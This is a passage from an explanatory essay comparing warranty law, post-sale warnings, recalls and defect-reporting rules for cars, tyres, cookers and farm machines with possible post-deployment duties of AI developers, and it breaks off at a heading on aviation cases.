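# Manufacturer warranties and post-sale duties as a precedent for the obligations of AI developers after deployment

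## What a warranty promises and what else binds a maker after sale

In most countries, the seller or maker of a product has to put right certain faults that appear after sale, and a maker that learns of a danger may have to warn owners, report to a regulator or take the product back. Lawyers call these post-sale duties. They developed for physical goods such as cars, aircraft, medical devices and kitchen appliances. Companies now also release artificial intelligence models to very large numbers of people, and these too can have faults that nobody noticed before release. Lawyers and legislators have therefore begun to ask whether an AI developer, meaning the organisation that trains a model and releases it or offers access to it, should have similar duties.

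The older duties depend on somebody learning of the fault, the maker being able to reach the product's owners, and somebody being able to change the product and pay for the change. The duties also have to end at some point, because no company can indefinitely service everything it has sold.

### One pressure cooker, three kinds of duty

In November 2018 Georgina Perez bought a Crock-Pot Express, an electric pot that also works as a pressure cooker, at a Target store, according to Burg Simpson's *Perez First Amended Complaint* (2023) from her later lawsuit. On 3 June 2019 it burned 13% of her body. The problem was the lid. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order* on damages recounts that an engineer who testified for Perez found five lid positions that let the cooker switch on, only one of which locked the lid.

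A fault like this can trigger a contractual duty. Under Crock-Pot's *Warranty* (July 2024), Sunbeam Products promises the original buyer that the product will be free from manufacturing defects for one year, and it replaces a defective one. A buyer in Perez's position would get another cooker, worth perhaps $100. The terms exclude liability for any further loss. They also mention only manufacturing defects, whereas the engineer blamed the design, and some US courts have read similar wording to exclude design defects.

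Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, protects anyone a product injures, including people who didn't buy it. Perez sued Sunbeam and its parent, Newell Brands, and in December 2024 a jury found for her on both the sale of a defective product and negligence, though it put 10% of the fault on her. The jury awarded $55.5 million, which Colorado's statutory caps cut to about $9.1 million with interest. Half of that was exemplary damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The companies tried to overturn the verdict and failed, as Curley (2026) reported in *Sunbeam, Newell Can't Get Redo Of $9M Multicooker Verdict*.

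The maker owes the remaining duty to the state. On 24 November 2020 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator for household goods, announced a recall of about 914,430 of the cookers. By then Sunbeam had received 119 reports of lids coming off and 99 of burns, according to CPSC's *Crock-Pot 6-Quart Express Crock Multi-Cookers Recalled by Sunbeam Products* (2020). A recall is an organised effort to repair, replace or refund a defective product, or to take it out of use. In this one, owners could get a free replacement lid even if their warranty had expired.

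The dates in the District Court order suggest that a recall does not necessarily end the matter. The companies told the CPSC about twenty incidents in August 2018 and sent it a list of design changes in September. Perez bought her cooker two months later, and it already had the updated lid. In the engineer's opinion, only one change on the list, a taller cover over the magnet in the lid, could have fixed the fault, and her cooker did not have it. The recall then gave other owners a lid like hers, and the judge found no evidence that the recall had worked.

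Regulation differs from the other two duties in that the maker has to move first. A warranty claim needs a complaining buyer and a tort suit needs an injured person, but US law requires a company to report a dangerous defect on its own initiative. The CPSC treats "immediately" as within 24 hours, as it explained in CPSC's *Gree Agrees to Pay Record $15.45 Million Civil Penalty*. Gree, a Chinese manufacturer, had sold more than 2.5 million dehumidifiers in the United States, some of which overheated and caught fire. It changed the design to fix the problem but, the CPSC charged, told the agency about neither the fires nor the changes in time. Repairing next year's model discharges no duty to the people who own this year's. (Courts in many US states also recognise a tort duty to warn owners of dangers that come to light after sale.)

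Carrying out one duty can extend another. When Samsung recalled top-loading washing machines whose tops could fly off, owners who chose a repair also got an extra year of warranty, according to CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Top-Load Washing Machines Due to Risk of Impact Injuries* (2016).

### Express and implied warranties

Warranty law in the United States comes mostly from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on the sale of goods that every state except Louisiana has adopted, with local variations. An express warranty is a seller's stated promise about what a product is or will do. Under section 2-313, enacted by the Hawaii State Legislature as *Express warranties by affirmation, promise, description, sample*, a seller creates one by stating a fact about the goods, making a promise about them, describing them or showing a sample, if this becomes "part of the basis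 of the bargain". The seller need not use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. Praise and opinion do not count (Public.Law, *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313*). On a cooker's box, "will not heat unless the lid is locked" would very likely be a warranty, but "the last cooker you will ever need" would not.

An implied warranty is a promise of basic quality that the law adds to a sale even if the seller says nothing. The main one is merchantability. Section 2-314 of the New York State Senate's *Implied Warranty* provides that a merchant who deals in the kind of goods sold warrants that they would "pass without objection in the trade" and are fit for their ordinary purposes. The standard is modest enough that a mediocre cooker meets it, though one that erupts in normal use probably does not. Section 2-315 adds a warranty of fitness for a particular purpose, which arises when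 the seller has reason to know what the buyer wants the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement to choose them.

Sellers can disclaim much of this. Under Section 2-316, a disclaimer of merchantability must mention merchantability by name and, if written, must be conspicuous, which is why warranty leaflets print disclaimers in capital letters. A disclaimer of fitness for a particular purpose must be both written and conspicuous. Words such as "as is" usually disclaim all the implied warranties at once. Express warranties are harder to disclaim, because a disclaimer has no effect where it flatly contradicts a promise the seller made.

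A seller may also keep the warranty but limit what the buyer can recover for a breach. Section 2-719, in the New York State Senate's *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy*, permits a contract that restricts the buyer to a refund, or to repair and replacement. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-719* gives two limits on this power. If the agreed remedy fails "of its essential purpose", the buyer recovers the ordinary remedies of the Code. A clause that excludes damages for bodily injury from consumer goods is prima facie unconscionable, meaning that a court will refuse to enforce it unless the seller can justify it. A court may therefore refuse to apply the blanket exclusion in the Crock-Pot terms to bodily injuries.

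The idea of a failed remedy matters most for a common defect, one present in every copy of a product. Replacement is a sensible remedy when one cooker in a thousand leaves the factory with a cracked valve. But if every cooker has the same bad lid, the replacement has it too, and the buyer has a decent argument that the remedy has failed. It is hard to predict whether a court would agree. The law firm Masuda Funai's *Are Remedies Limitations Enforceable* (2019) says this area of law has "tormented courts for decades". According to the annotations of the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes, whether a remedy has failed is a question of fact, and Kansas courts had not settled whether an exclusion of consequential damages still applies when a remedy fails.

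Buyers who have accepted goods also have an obligation under Section 2-607. They must notify the seller within a reasonable time after they discover a breach or should have discovered it, or they lose every remedy for that breach. The rule gives the seller a chance to fix the problem before a lawsuit and, as a side effect, makes users a source of information about faults.

### Condition at delivery and repair afterwards

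Warranty leaflets tend not to distinguish between two promises. One is about the product's condition at delivery. If the product is defective then, the seller has already broken that promise, even if nobody notices the defect for three years. Section 2-725 of the UCC therefore gives the buyer four years from delivery to sue, unless the warranty explicitly extends to future performance.

The other promise is that the maker will repair or replace a part if it fails within the year. Many courts, though not all, hold that a maker breaks this promise only when it fails to carry out the repair. The terms for a rival pressure cooker, the Ninja Foodi OP300, contain both promises. SharkNinja warrants that the unit will be free from defects in material and workmanship for a year, and separately promises to repair or replace parts that it deems defective "in SharkNinja's sole discretion". A replacement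 unit is covered for six months or the rest of the original year, whichever is longer.

These are very different commercial commitments. A company that promises only good condition at delivery need do nothing more after the goods leave the warehouse unless someone sues. A company that promises repairs must keep parts, staff and a way for owners to contact it for as long as the promise lasts.

### What statutes add in the United States and Europe

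By the 1970s, written warranties in the United States had a poor reputation, partly because a leaflet headed "warranty" could take away more rights than it gave. Congress responded in 1975 with the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act. The Act does not require businesses to offer a written warranty, but a business that offers one on a consumer product must label it "full" or "limited" (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *FTC Warns Against Warranty Conditions That Violate Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act*, 2018). Under a full warranty, the company must provide warranty service to anyone who owns the product during the warranty period, and it may not limit how long the implied warranties last. It must also offer a refund or replacement if a reasonable number of repair attempts fail. Nearly all appliance makers offer limited warranties instead.

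Even then, the Act bars a company that gives a written warranty from disclaiming the implied ones. If the written warranty is limited, the company may shorten the implied warranties to the same length, but no further, and only if that length is reasonable. The Crock-Pot terms do this by limiting the implied warranties of merchantability and fitness to one year.

The U.S. Congress' *Magnuson-Moss Warranty—FTC Improvement Act* (2020) covers only consumer products, which it defines as tangible personal property normally used for personal, family or household purposes. It does not cover services or most industrial equipment.

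European law sets a minimum level of protection that the seller cannot remove. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/771* (2019) makes the seller liable to the consumer for any lack of conformity that exists at delivery and becomes apparent within two years. Most consumers could not prove that a fault was there from the start, so for at least the first year the directive presumes that it was. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the seller must repair or replace the goods free of charge, within a reasonable time and without significant inconvenience to the consumer. Until recently a repair only paused the two-year period, but since 31 July 2026, under a separate directive on repair, it extends the period once by twelve months.

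The European duty falls on the seller, whereas an American warranty leaflet usually binds the manufacturer. A European manufacturer can add a "commercial guarantee", which the current text of the sales directive (European Union, 2026) defines as an undertaking to refund the buyer or to replace, repair or service the goods, on top of the legal minimum. A companion directive gives consumers a remedy for faulty digital content and digital services (European Commission, *Consumer sales and guarantees*), and both directives include duties to supply updates.

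### The path of a single claim

A warranty claim is a buyer's request for repair, replacement or money, together with the maker's record of it. For a car, the claim goes through a dealer to the manufacturer. Suppose the gearbox starts to slip after eight months. The owner takes the car to a dealer, who looks up its identification number to confirm the date of sale and what the warranty covers. A technician finds the cause and judges whether it is a defect, ordinary wear or damage the owner caused. For an expensive job, the dealer usually asks the manufacturer to approve the work first. If the repair is covered, the dealer fits the new part, charges the owner nothing, and bills the manufacturer for parts and labour at agreed rates.

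The dealer's bill for a warranty repair typically lists the car, its mileage, the failed part, the complaint, the cause the technician found and the hours of work. The manufacturer checks the bill, pays or refuses, and sometimes asks for the old part to examine. Because the manufacturer won't pay without these details, the dealer has a good reason to supply them, and the manufacturer gets a description of the fault from someone who has inspected it firsthand.

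Warranty claims on cheap goods involve fewer steps and leave less of a record. Under older warranties for Rival slow cookers, the buyer went to the store during the first 30 days, as the JCS/THG leaflet shows. After that, under the Rival terms, the company's staff inspected the unit and chose whether to repair or replace it. A Crock-Pot buyer today fills in a web form, uploads photographs and proof of purchase, and may have to pay to post the cooker to the company. Ninja pays for shipping to the company but charges $20.95 to send back the repaired or replacement unit. Plenty of owners probably look at these steps and throw the product away, in which case the maker learns nothing about the fault.

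Warranty records also become sparser once coverage ends. SharkNinja sold the Foodi OP300 from January 2019 and recalled about 1.8 million of them in May 2025 because users could open the lid while the cooker was under pressure, according to CPSC's *SharkNinja Recalls 1.8 Million Foodi Multi-Function Pressure Cookers Due to Burn Hazard* (2025). Under a one-year warranty, anyone who had bought one before May 2024 could no longer file a claim by then. The recall notice lists 106 reports of burns and 26 lawsuits. Uninjured owners could get a free lid, but perhaps little else. A federal judge in California later dismissed a proposed class action over buyers' economic losses, as the company's lawyers report in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Shook Wins Early Dismissal of Recalled Pressure Cooker Class Action for SharkNinja*.

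### How AI models reach their users

An AI model can reach its users by three routes, and how well the developer can observe the model afterwards depends heavily on the route.

A hosted model runs on servers the developer controls, and users reach it over a network, through an app or a programming interface. The developer can therefore log what people ask and how the model responds, subject to privacy law and to contracts in which some business customers forbid it to keep their data. It can also change the model for everyone at once, or carry out a rollback, replacing a released version with an earlier one. It cannot see what people do with the answers. Users often reach the model through a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or product, and the developer may then know the deployer but none of the deployer's customers.

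Other models run on the customer's own machines, such as a hospital's servers, a phone or a factory controller. The developer or its distributor generally knows who took a copy, because it licensed or sold it to them. After that, the developer relies on telemetry, the data a product sends back to its maker about its condition and use. A customer may switch telemetry off or keep the machine off the internet. The developer can prepare a corrected version, but unless updates install automatically, the customer decides whether and when to use it.

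The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone may download, run and modify them. Download counts give a rough idea of interest, but they do not show who is running the model, how they have changed it, or what they use it for. The developer can publish a better version and remove the old one from its own page, but it cannot change or withdraw the copies people already have, some of which they will have retrained and passed on. Some developers also host their open-weight models and can correct the hosted version within hours, but this does not change the downloaded copies.

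## Firestone tyres: warranty claims as a source of warnings

On 9 August 2000 Bridgestone/Firestone announced a recall of about 14.4 million tyres, most of them on Ford Explorers, a popular sport utility vehicle. The tread could peel off at speed, causing drivers to lose control. Firestone had been receiving claims about such crashes for almost seven years. Sorting those claims by factory and date would have revealed a problem without anyone having to cut open a tyre.

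These tyres have two steel belts under the tread. The steel cords end in bare metal at the edge of the upper belt. Rubber sticks badly to bare metal, so cracks start there and slowly spread between the belts. After some years the upper belt and the tread may come off together.

Firestone received its first claim for a US crash in October 1993, according to the *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. The first fatal crash reported to Firestone happened in April 1995. From July 1997 Ford heard of similar crashes in Saudi Arabia and other hot countries. Ford eventually replaced the tyres there free of charge, but did not tell NHTSA about this until the summer of 2000.

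In March 1999 Ford asked Firestone how the tyre was performing in the United States. Firestone replied that customers were returning very few. Ford kept investigating, and that autumn the two companies began a survey that collected 243 tyres from four southwestern cities. Firestone's staff inspected them by eye and cut open only seven, of which six had begun to separate inside. Firestone nevertheless told Ford in April 2000 that the survey had "revealed no deficiencies". Ford was about to close its inquiry when NHTSA opened one on 2 May, based on 90 reports that included four deaths.

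### Two sets of records

Firestone kept two relevant kinds of records. The first covered warranty adjustments, the tyre trade's name for warranty claims, in which a customer returns a bad tyre and gets a new one or a credit. The second covered lawsuits and any allegation of injury, or of property damage worth more than the tyre. Firestone called these "claims", but "damage claims" is clearer.

Firestone looked for safety problems in the wrong data. *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, by the Princeton economists Krueger and Mas (2002), recounts congressional testimony that the company monitored safety through product tests, warranty adjustments and returned tyres, and did not look closely at damage claims for safety purposes until July 2000. A Ford engineer testified that he had asked for the claims data in 1999 and that Firestone said it had none. Yet a list of internal Firestone papers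 from the consumer group Public Citizen includes a year-end claims analysis for 1996, so someone was compiling the claims, presumably for a purpose other than safety.

The overall adjustment rate was a poor guide because people return tyres for all sorts of reasons. Claybrook (2001), the president of Public Citizen, pointed out in *Firestone Report Reveals News Data Supporting Recall of Non-Decatur Wilderness AT Tires* that this rate was about the same at the three main factories. Damage claims differed between factories by a factor of ten. The pattern appeared in the adjustment records only when tread separations were counted separately from other complaints. Krueger and Mas calculate that by 2000 tread separation had led owners to return one in every 400 tyres that the factory in Decatur, Illinois, made in 1995.

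### What the damage claims showed

Every tyre carries a code that gives the factory and week of manufacture. NHTSA could therefore sort the damage claims by factory and age, and divide them by the number of tyres each factory had made. For the ATX, the older of the two recalled models, there were about 1,000 tread-separation claims per million tyres made in Decatur, compared with close to 200 for Wilson, North Carolina, and close to 100 for Joliette, Quebec.

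Even Joliette's rate was high compared with a competitor's. For the 1995 to 1997 model years, Ford fitted Explorers with about 2.4 million Goodyear tyres and about as many Firestones of the same size. The Goodyears led to one tread-separation claim and the Firestones to 486. Firestone partly blamed the Explorer, but this comparison makes that hard to accept as the main explanation.

The August recall covered all ATX tyres of one size but, of the newer Wilderness AT tyres, only those made in Decatur. Firestone argued that the other Wilderness tyres failed less often, but they were also younger, and this kind of tyre rarely fails in its first years. When NHTSA compared the models at the same age, the unrecalled Wilderness tyres from Wilson and Joliette did as badly as the recalled ATX tyres from those factories, or worse. The agency also allowed for tyres that had already worn out. Firestone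 estimated that fewer than 40% remain in use after five years, so the failure rate per tyre made understates the danger of those still on the road. In October 2001 NHTSA reached an initial decision that Wilderness tyres made before May 1998 were defective when fitted to sport utility vehicles, and Firestone recalled more tyres that month.

NHTSA's engineering explanation was that a strip of rubber between the belt edges was too thin, but the law did not strictly require an explanation. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court had held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal use, and that its performance record alone can prove the defect.

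Krueger and Mas suspected that Decatur was so much worse because of a labour dispute. Decatur's workers had no contract from April 1994 to December 1996 and were on strike for ten months of that time. Firestone hired replacement workers and moved to twelve-hour shifts. Wilson had no union, and a shorter strike at Joliette involved no replacement workers, so these two factories could serve as a comparison.

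The economists took damage claims on 2,597 tyres and grouped them by factory, year of manufacture and year of failure. They then fitted a model in which the expected number of claims in each group is

exp(a + b × log of tyres made + c × Decatur + d × dispute years + e × Decatur in dispute years + terms for the tyre's age and type).

The coefficient e measures how much Decatur changed during the dispute, beyond any change at the other two factories. Its estimated value is 1.48, and exp(1.48) is about 4.4, so the dispute-era tyres from Decatur drew more than four times as many claims as would be expected from the other factors. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 1.5 to 12, but the raw figures support it. Decatur made only 9% of these tyres in the dispute years, yet they account for about half the failures.

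Decatur's dispute-era tyres also burst sooner in Firestone's own high-speed laboratory tests, which hold temperature constant, so it is less likely that they failed more often because they went to hotter states. (All of them still passed the standard for their speed rating.) The month of manufacture suggests a more complicated cause than unskilled replacement workers. Claims peaked for tyres made in early 1994, when Firestone was demanding concessions, and again for those made in late 1995 and early 1996, when returning strikers worked beside the people who had taken their jobs. Krueger and Mas call their evidence circumstantial, but it narrows the problem to one factory and a few months, whereas the companies' laboratories had failed to find any single defect behind the failures. They also estimate that the recall prevented about 249 deaths over the following five years, which suggests that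 an earlier recall might have prevented more.

### How a count becomes a warning

Suppose a factory has 20,000 cars on the road and, judging by similar cars from elsewhere, they should produce six steering claims a quarter. This quarter they produce 18. If claims arrive independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k claims is

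e^(−6) × 6^k / k!

Adding this up for 18 claims and every higher number gives about 0.00006, so chance alone would produce such a quarter about 6 times in 100,000. Before a mechanic has looked at any of these cars, the maker can be fairly sure that something is different about them, but it does not yet know what. The cars may share a bad part, or the factory may have sent them to a region with rough roads, so the next step is to read the 18 records and inspect a few cars.

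A company that monitors many claim counts needs a high threshold for raising an alarm. If it checks 24 categories of fault at 20 factories every quarter, it makes 1,920 comparisons a year. If the expected number of claims in each is six, a count of 18 or more will occur by chance about once in nine years. An alarm set at 12 claims would go off by chance nearly 40 times a year, and the staff would soon learn to ignore it.

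The effect of under-reporting depends on whether it is even. If one in three owners with the fault makes a claim, the expected six claims represent 18 faults and the actual 18 represent 54. The maker underestimates the harm, but claims are still three times the expected number, so the alarm is correct. If only one owner in nine makes a claim, the same faults yield six claims where the maker expected two. Chance alone produces a count that high about 17 times in 1,000. Across 1,920 comparisons a year, that means about 32 false alarms, and the maker cannot easily tell the real defect from them.

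Uneven reporting is worse because it can hide faults or cause false alarms. If the factory's customers complain a third as often as others, 54 faults yield the normal six claims and raise no alarm. If a news story makes them complain three times as often, sound cars can yield 18 claims. For this reason, Krueger and Mas left out most complaints that reached NHTSA after the recall announcement.

Reporting drops most predictably when the warranty ends and owners turn to garages that have no dealings with the maker, just as parts begin to wear. Damage claims can continue, but they are expensive. Safety Research & Strategies (2014), a consultancy that has collected cases of old tyres failing, estimates that a lawsuit is worthwhile only when at least several hundred thousand dollars are at stake, which means that many lesser injuries go unrecorded.

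A company's handling of claims can also distort the count. The data Firestone submitted to NHTSA left out claims without a valid ten-digit tyre code, although many of its competitors included such claims. If a company counts only the claims it pays, its products will seem better as it refuses more claims. A quiet settlement may stay in the company's files, but other injured owners and their lawyers are less likely to hear of it.

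### The early warning rule

Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act within three months of the recall. Under the Act NHTSA wrote an early warning rule, Part 579 of its regulations, which obliges makers to hand over the kind of records that Firestone had neglected. About 273 manufacturers now report each year, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025). They include makers of cars, lorries, motorcycles, trailers, tyres and child seats. A carmaker that produces fewer than 5,000 vehicles a year has to report only deaths. A larger one sends the following:

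| Material | Detail | When |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and notices alleging that a defect caused death or injury | Each incident, with the vehicle and the suspected part | Quarterly |
| Warranty claims, property damage claims, consumer complaints and field reports | Counts only, by model, model year and type of fault | Quarterly |
| Field reports by the maker's own staff, which describe a malfunction | Full copies | Quarterly |
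| Bulletins to dealers and owners | Full copies | Monthly |
| Recalls abroad of similar vehicles | A report of each | Within five working days |

The last row would have covered Ford's replacement of tyres in the Middle East. The rule's definition of a claim, as the Center for Auto Safety's *49 CFR Part 579* reproduces it, also includes claims the company rejected and those it settled without a written demand.

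NHTSA uses statistical tests to pick out unusual counts and field reports for staff to examine. Staff pass suspicious patterns to screeners, who also read complaints that drivers send directly to the agency and can propose an investigation. NHTSA keeps the warranty, complaint and field report data confidential, so an outside economist cannot easily repeat Krueger and Mas's tyre analysis for a newer product.

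The rule's design can leave some faults undetected. It covers only about the last ten model years. It also sorts faults into about two dozen categories, although an average vehicle may have over 15,000 components, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's audit *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015). A faulty airbag part inside a seat could go under airbags, seats or the electrical system. The maker does not have to count a warranty claim that fits none of the categories unless the vehicle caught fire or rolled over, according to the text of the rule on FindLaw.

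### The General Motors ignition switch

The hardest test of the rule involved a cheap part, the ignition switch in several General Motors (GM) models. A knock from the driver's knee could turn the switch out of the "run" position, which stopped the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million in the United States. By June 2015 its compensation fund had accepted 114 claims for deaths.

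NHTSA had been receiving evidence since 2003. The DOT Office of Inspector General counted about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports from GM on the affected vehicles, plus 9,266 complaints from drivers. One driver wrote in June 2005 that "even with the slightest touch, the car will shut off while in motion".

The rule places the ignition switch under "electrical system", but GM spread this evidence across several categories. It filed one employee's account of a knee stopping the car under "engine and engine cooling", a similar account under "electrical", and a bulletin to dealers about the problem under "steering". It listed no component for a fatal crash in Wisconsin, although the attached police report said that the switch had probably slipped and disabled the airbags.

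NHTSA's own mistakes added to the problems caused by GM's sloppy filing. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the documents on the Wisconsin crash in 2007, and neither made the connection. That September, a screener proposed an investigation into airbags that had failed to open. A panel rejected the proposal in November, partly because the complaint rate looked similar to that of other cars and partly because it misunderstood when the airbags should open. The panel asked a screener to keep monitoring the issue, but the screener left in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2012 GM switched to a newer word-processor format that NHTSA's software could not read, and staff did not notice until after the recall that they had missed most of the relevant field reports.

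The audit found wider weaknesses. One employee screened about 330 complaints from drivers a day, alongside other work, and set aside nine in ten. NHTSA ran its statistical tests without working out what results to expect if there were no defect, which is like seeing the 18 claims without knowing to expect six. It had never used its power to inspect makers' records, and its director of defect investigations spoke of an "honor system". Some makers wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid the word "fire". Another had left out about 1,700 death and injury claims, which came to light when the maker itself reported the omission.

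The duty to report did what Congress could reasonably expect of it, since the evidence reached the agency years before the recall. But it saved few people, because too few staff had the time or training to understand the evidence.

Fixing the system took a long time. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that NHTSA had written a training plan in response to an earlier audit but had not carried it out. Two years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2018) still found weak checks on what manufacturers told the agency about recalls. The auditors' file on the 2015 recommendations did not close until October 2024. NHTSA now questions manufacturers more often, and its follow-up inquiries about deaths and injuries rose from about 190 a year to 1,719. But gaps remain. When a member of the public sent in a list of fatal trailer crashes that he believed manufacturers had failed to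 report, the agency found that most fell outside the rule, often because the trailer was too old. However, he was apparently right about one crash, and he was right that one trailer manufacturer had missed several quarters of reports.

### What counts as a claim against an AI system

An AI developer has no dealers to inspect failed parts, but it receives complaints that resemble warranty claims. Users mark answers as bad, subscribers ask for refunds, and a deployer might open a support ticket because the model has begun to misread invoices. Someone may also file an incident report after a serious harm, and some recent AI laws require developers to do so.

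These records vary in value as much as Firestone's did. A thumbs-down takes the user almost no effort and often comes without a reason. A good support ticket includes the input that failed, the date and the model version, which serve the same purpose as the code on a tyre. The developer also needs to know how many similar requests succeeded, which it can find out for a hosted model but not for downloaded copies.

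Faults are probably under-reported far more for AI models than for cars. Drivers notice when the engine stops, but a person who asks a model whether two medicines are safe together often cannot tell that a fluent answer is wrong, because they do not already know the answer. Any harm may come weeks later and look like bad luck or a doctor's mistake. Users who spot an error tend to rephrase the question and carry on. Users of a free service have no money to recover by complaining. When the model is part of another company's product, that company gets the complaint and may work around the fault without telling the developer. A developer that fears lawsuits may also prefer not to look hard for faults.

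As a result, complaints will over-represent failures that annoy people immediately, such as refusals and code that does not run. Few complaints will be about plausible falsehoods, however common they are. A developer that treats a low complaint rate as proof of quality would repeat the mistake Firestone made in its answer to Ford.

For its tyre investigation, NHTSA used claims but also collected tyres at random in the southern states, where most of the failures had happened, and scanned them for internal cracks. Many were close to coming apart. The developer of a hosted model can similarly have experts check a random sample of the model's answers, where it may lawfully read them. This costs money and will miss rare faults, but it can find faults that users have not noticed.

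## Farm machines, presses and aircraft: when courts require a warning, a recall or a retrofit

A federal agency can order a recall of faulty cars, tyres and cookers. No agency had that power over farm and factory machines when Boyle reviewed the case law in *The Expanding Post-Sale Duty of a Manufacturer* (1996), so people hurt by such machines asked the courts to create a duty that no statute provided. Most American courts will require a warning, but very few will make a company recall a machine or retrofit it, meaning make a safety change after sale.

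### Sections 10 and 11 of the Restatement

Many judges start from a Restatement, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. A Restatement binds nobody until a court adopts it. Under section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, from 1998, a seller is liable for harm to people or property if it failed to give a warning after the sale that a reasonable seller would have given. A reasonable seller would warn if four conditions hold:

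1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, of a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
2. The seller can identify the people who might need a warning, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The judge must find some evidence for each condition before a jury may consider the claim.

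A federal judge in New Hampshire applied the list to a golf car in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012). Roderick Jenks fell off the back of the car in July 2006 and was seriously injured. The only warning against riding there was on the dashboard, where a person on the back would not see it. Three years before the accident, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in the same kind of fall wrote to the maker, Textron, asking for a warning on the back. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for details but apparently told nobody else in the company. Textron also knew who owned the car, because the owner used to ask it for replacement stickers. Textron objected that the speedway's staff already understood the danger. The judge answered that the test is what a reasonable seller would assume about users, and that the dashboard sticker suggested Textron assumed they did not know. The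 judge allowed the claim to go to trial.

Section 11 is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive specifically requires the recall or the seller undertakes one voluntarily, and the seller then acts unreasonably. The drafters included voluntary recalls so that a company could not reduce its obligations by acting just before a regulator did. They rejected any wider duty because makers constantly improve their products, and a recall after every improvement would bring "incalculable costs". Oddly, without a government order, a maker risks less under section 11 by doing nothing than by starting a recall and handling it unreasonably.

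Courts have treated the two sections differently. *Proximity-Driven Liability* (Smith, 2013) cites a survey that found more than thirty states had adopted some version of a post-sale duty. A few states, including Illinois and Mississippi, recognise no post-sale duty to warn. Courts are close to unanimous in refusing to create a duty to recall. Bexis, who blogs from the defence side of drug and device litigation, has collected such refusals under the law of more than thirty states, though many are federal judges' predictions of what a state court would decide. A federal court applying Virginia law found no duty to recall even in the litigation over General Motors' ignition switch.

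### The cultivator and the press

Ryan Patton's father bought a Wil-Rich field cultivator in 1977. The machine was 28 feet wide and had two wings that folded up to vertical. A lock pin and a hydraulic cylinder each held a wing up, but the cylinder could do so only when fully charged. On 21 April 1990 Patton replaced a cylinder, stood under the raised wing and pulled out the pin, and the wing fell on him. The wings had no warning label, and the manual did not explain how to change a cylinder.

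Wil-Rich had known of similar accidents since about 1983. In October 1983 its competitor Deere began a compulsory programme to make its own folding cultivators safer. A Wil-Rich vice-president heard of the programme four or five years later, and considered it an acceptable risk not to retrofit the company's machines.

In *Patton v. Hutchinson Wil-Rich Mfg. Co* (1993), the Supreme Court of Kansas answered a federal court's question about Kansas law by recognising a post-sale duty to warn. The duty applies only to life-threatening defects that were present at manufacture and that the maker could not have foreseen at the time of sale, and it covers only buyers whom the maker can readily identify or trace. The court listed eight factors for deciding what is reasonable: the nature of the harm, its likelihood, the number of people affected, the cost of finding and contacting users, the industry,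 the type of product, the number of units sold, and whatever else the maker has done about the problem.

Much depends on the fourth factor, cost. The judges quoted a Wisconsin court that, in a case about a sausage-stuffing machine, called it unreasonable to expect yearly warnings about household goods up to 35 years old. The cultivator was a better candidate for a warning because Wil-Rich's dealer kept a list of the equipment its customers had bought, and had repaired this machine's cylinders in September 1987. The judges added that telling the dealer might be enough in some cases.

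The judges refused to require a recall or retrofit because, they said, agencies and legislatures can better weigh the costs. They pointed to federal recall statutes for cars, consumer products, boats and medical devices. None of those statutes covered a cultivator, so there was no agency to make the decision the judges had declined to make.

According to LexPlug's case summary, *Lovick v. Wil-Rich*, the company put new warning labels on new cultivators from 1988 but did nothing about the old ones. In May 1993 a wing fell on Leo Lovick, an Iowa farmer using a 1981 model. Wil-Rich showed that it could reach its customers in 1994, when it began notifying owners of older machines and offered them a backup latch.

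The Michigan Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc* (1995) concerned a press brake, a machine that bends sheet metal, which Cincinnati Incorporated built in 1964. In 1986 Michael Gregory lost his thumb in the press when he bent down to pick up a piece of metal and rested his hand under the ram while his foot was on the pedal. The trial judge told the jury that a manufacturer who learns of a design defect after sale must take reasonable steps to correct it, and the jury awarded $1 million.

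The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. The majority reasoned that if the 1964 design was careless, Gregory could recover for that, and adding a duty to repair would only confuse the jury. If the design was acceptable in 1964, the majority thought a duty to repair would punish the company for later progress in safety. Under this reasoning, people injured by a machine that was acceptable when it was made cannot recover for its design or for the maker's failure to improve it afterwards. A separate opinion in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc* would have allowed the duty-to-repair theory because there was substantial evidence that the press had been unreasonably dangerous from the start.

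The majority did not rule out a duty to repair where the maker has assumed one or has a "controlling relationship" with the owner, but Cincinnati met neither condition. It had made two service calls, in 1967 and 1973, sent nearly thirty mailings about safety options, and quoted prices for an upgrade when Gregory's employer asked. The mailings show that the company could find its customer, but the customer still decided whether to buy a guard.

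### Three aviation cases

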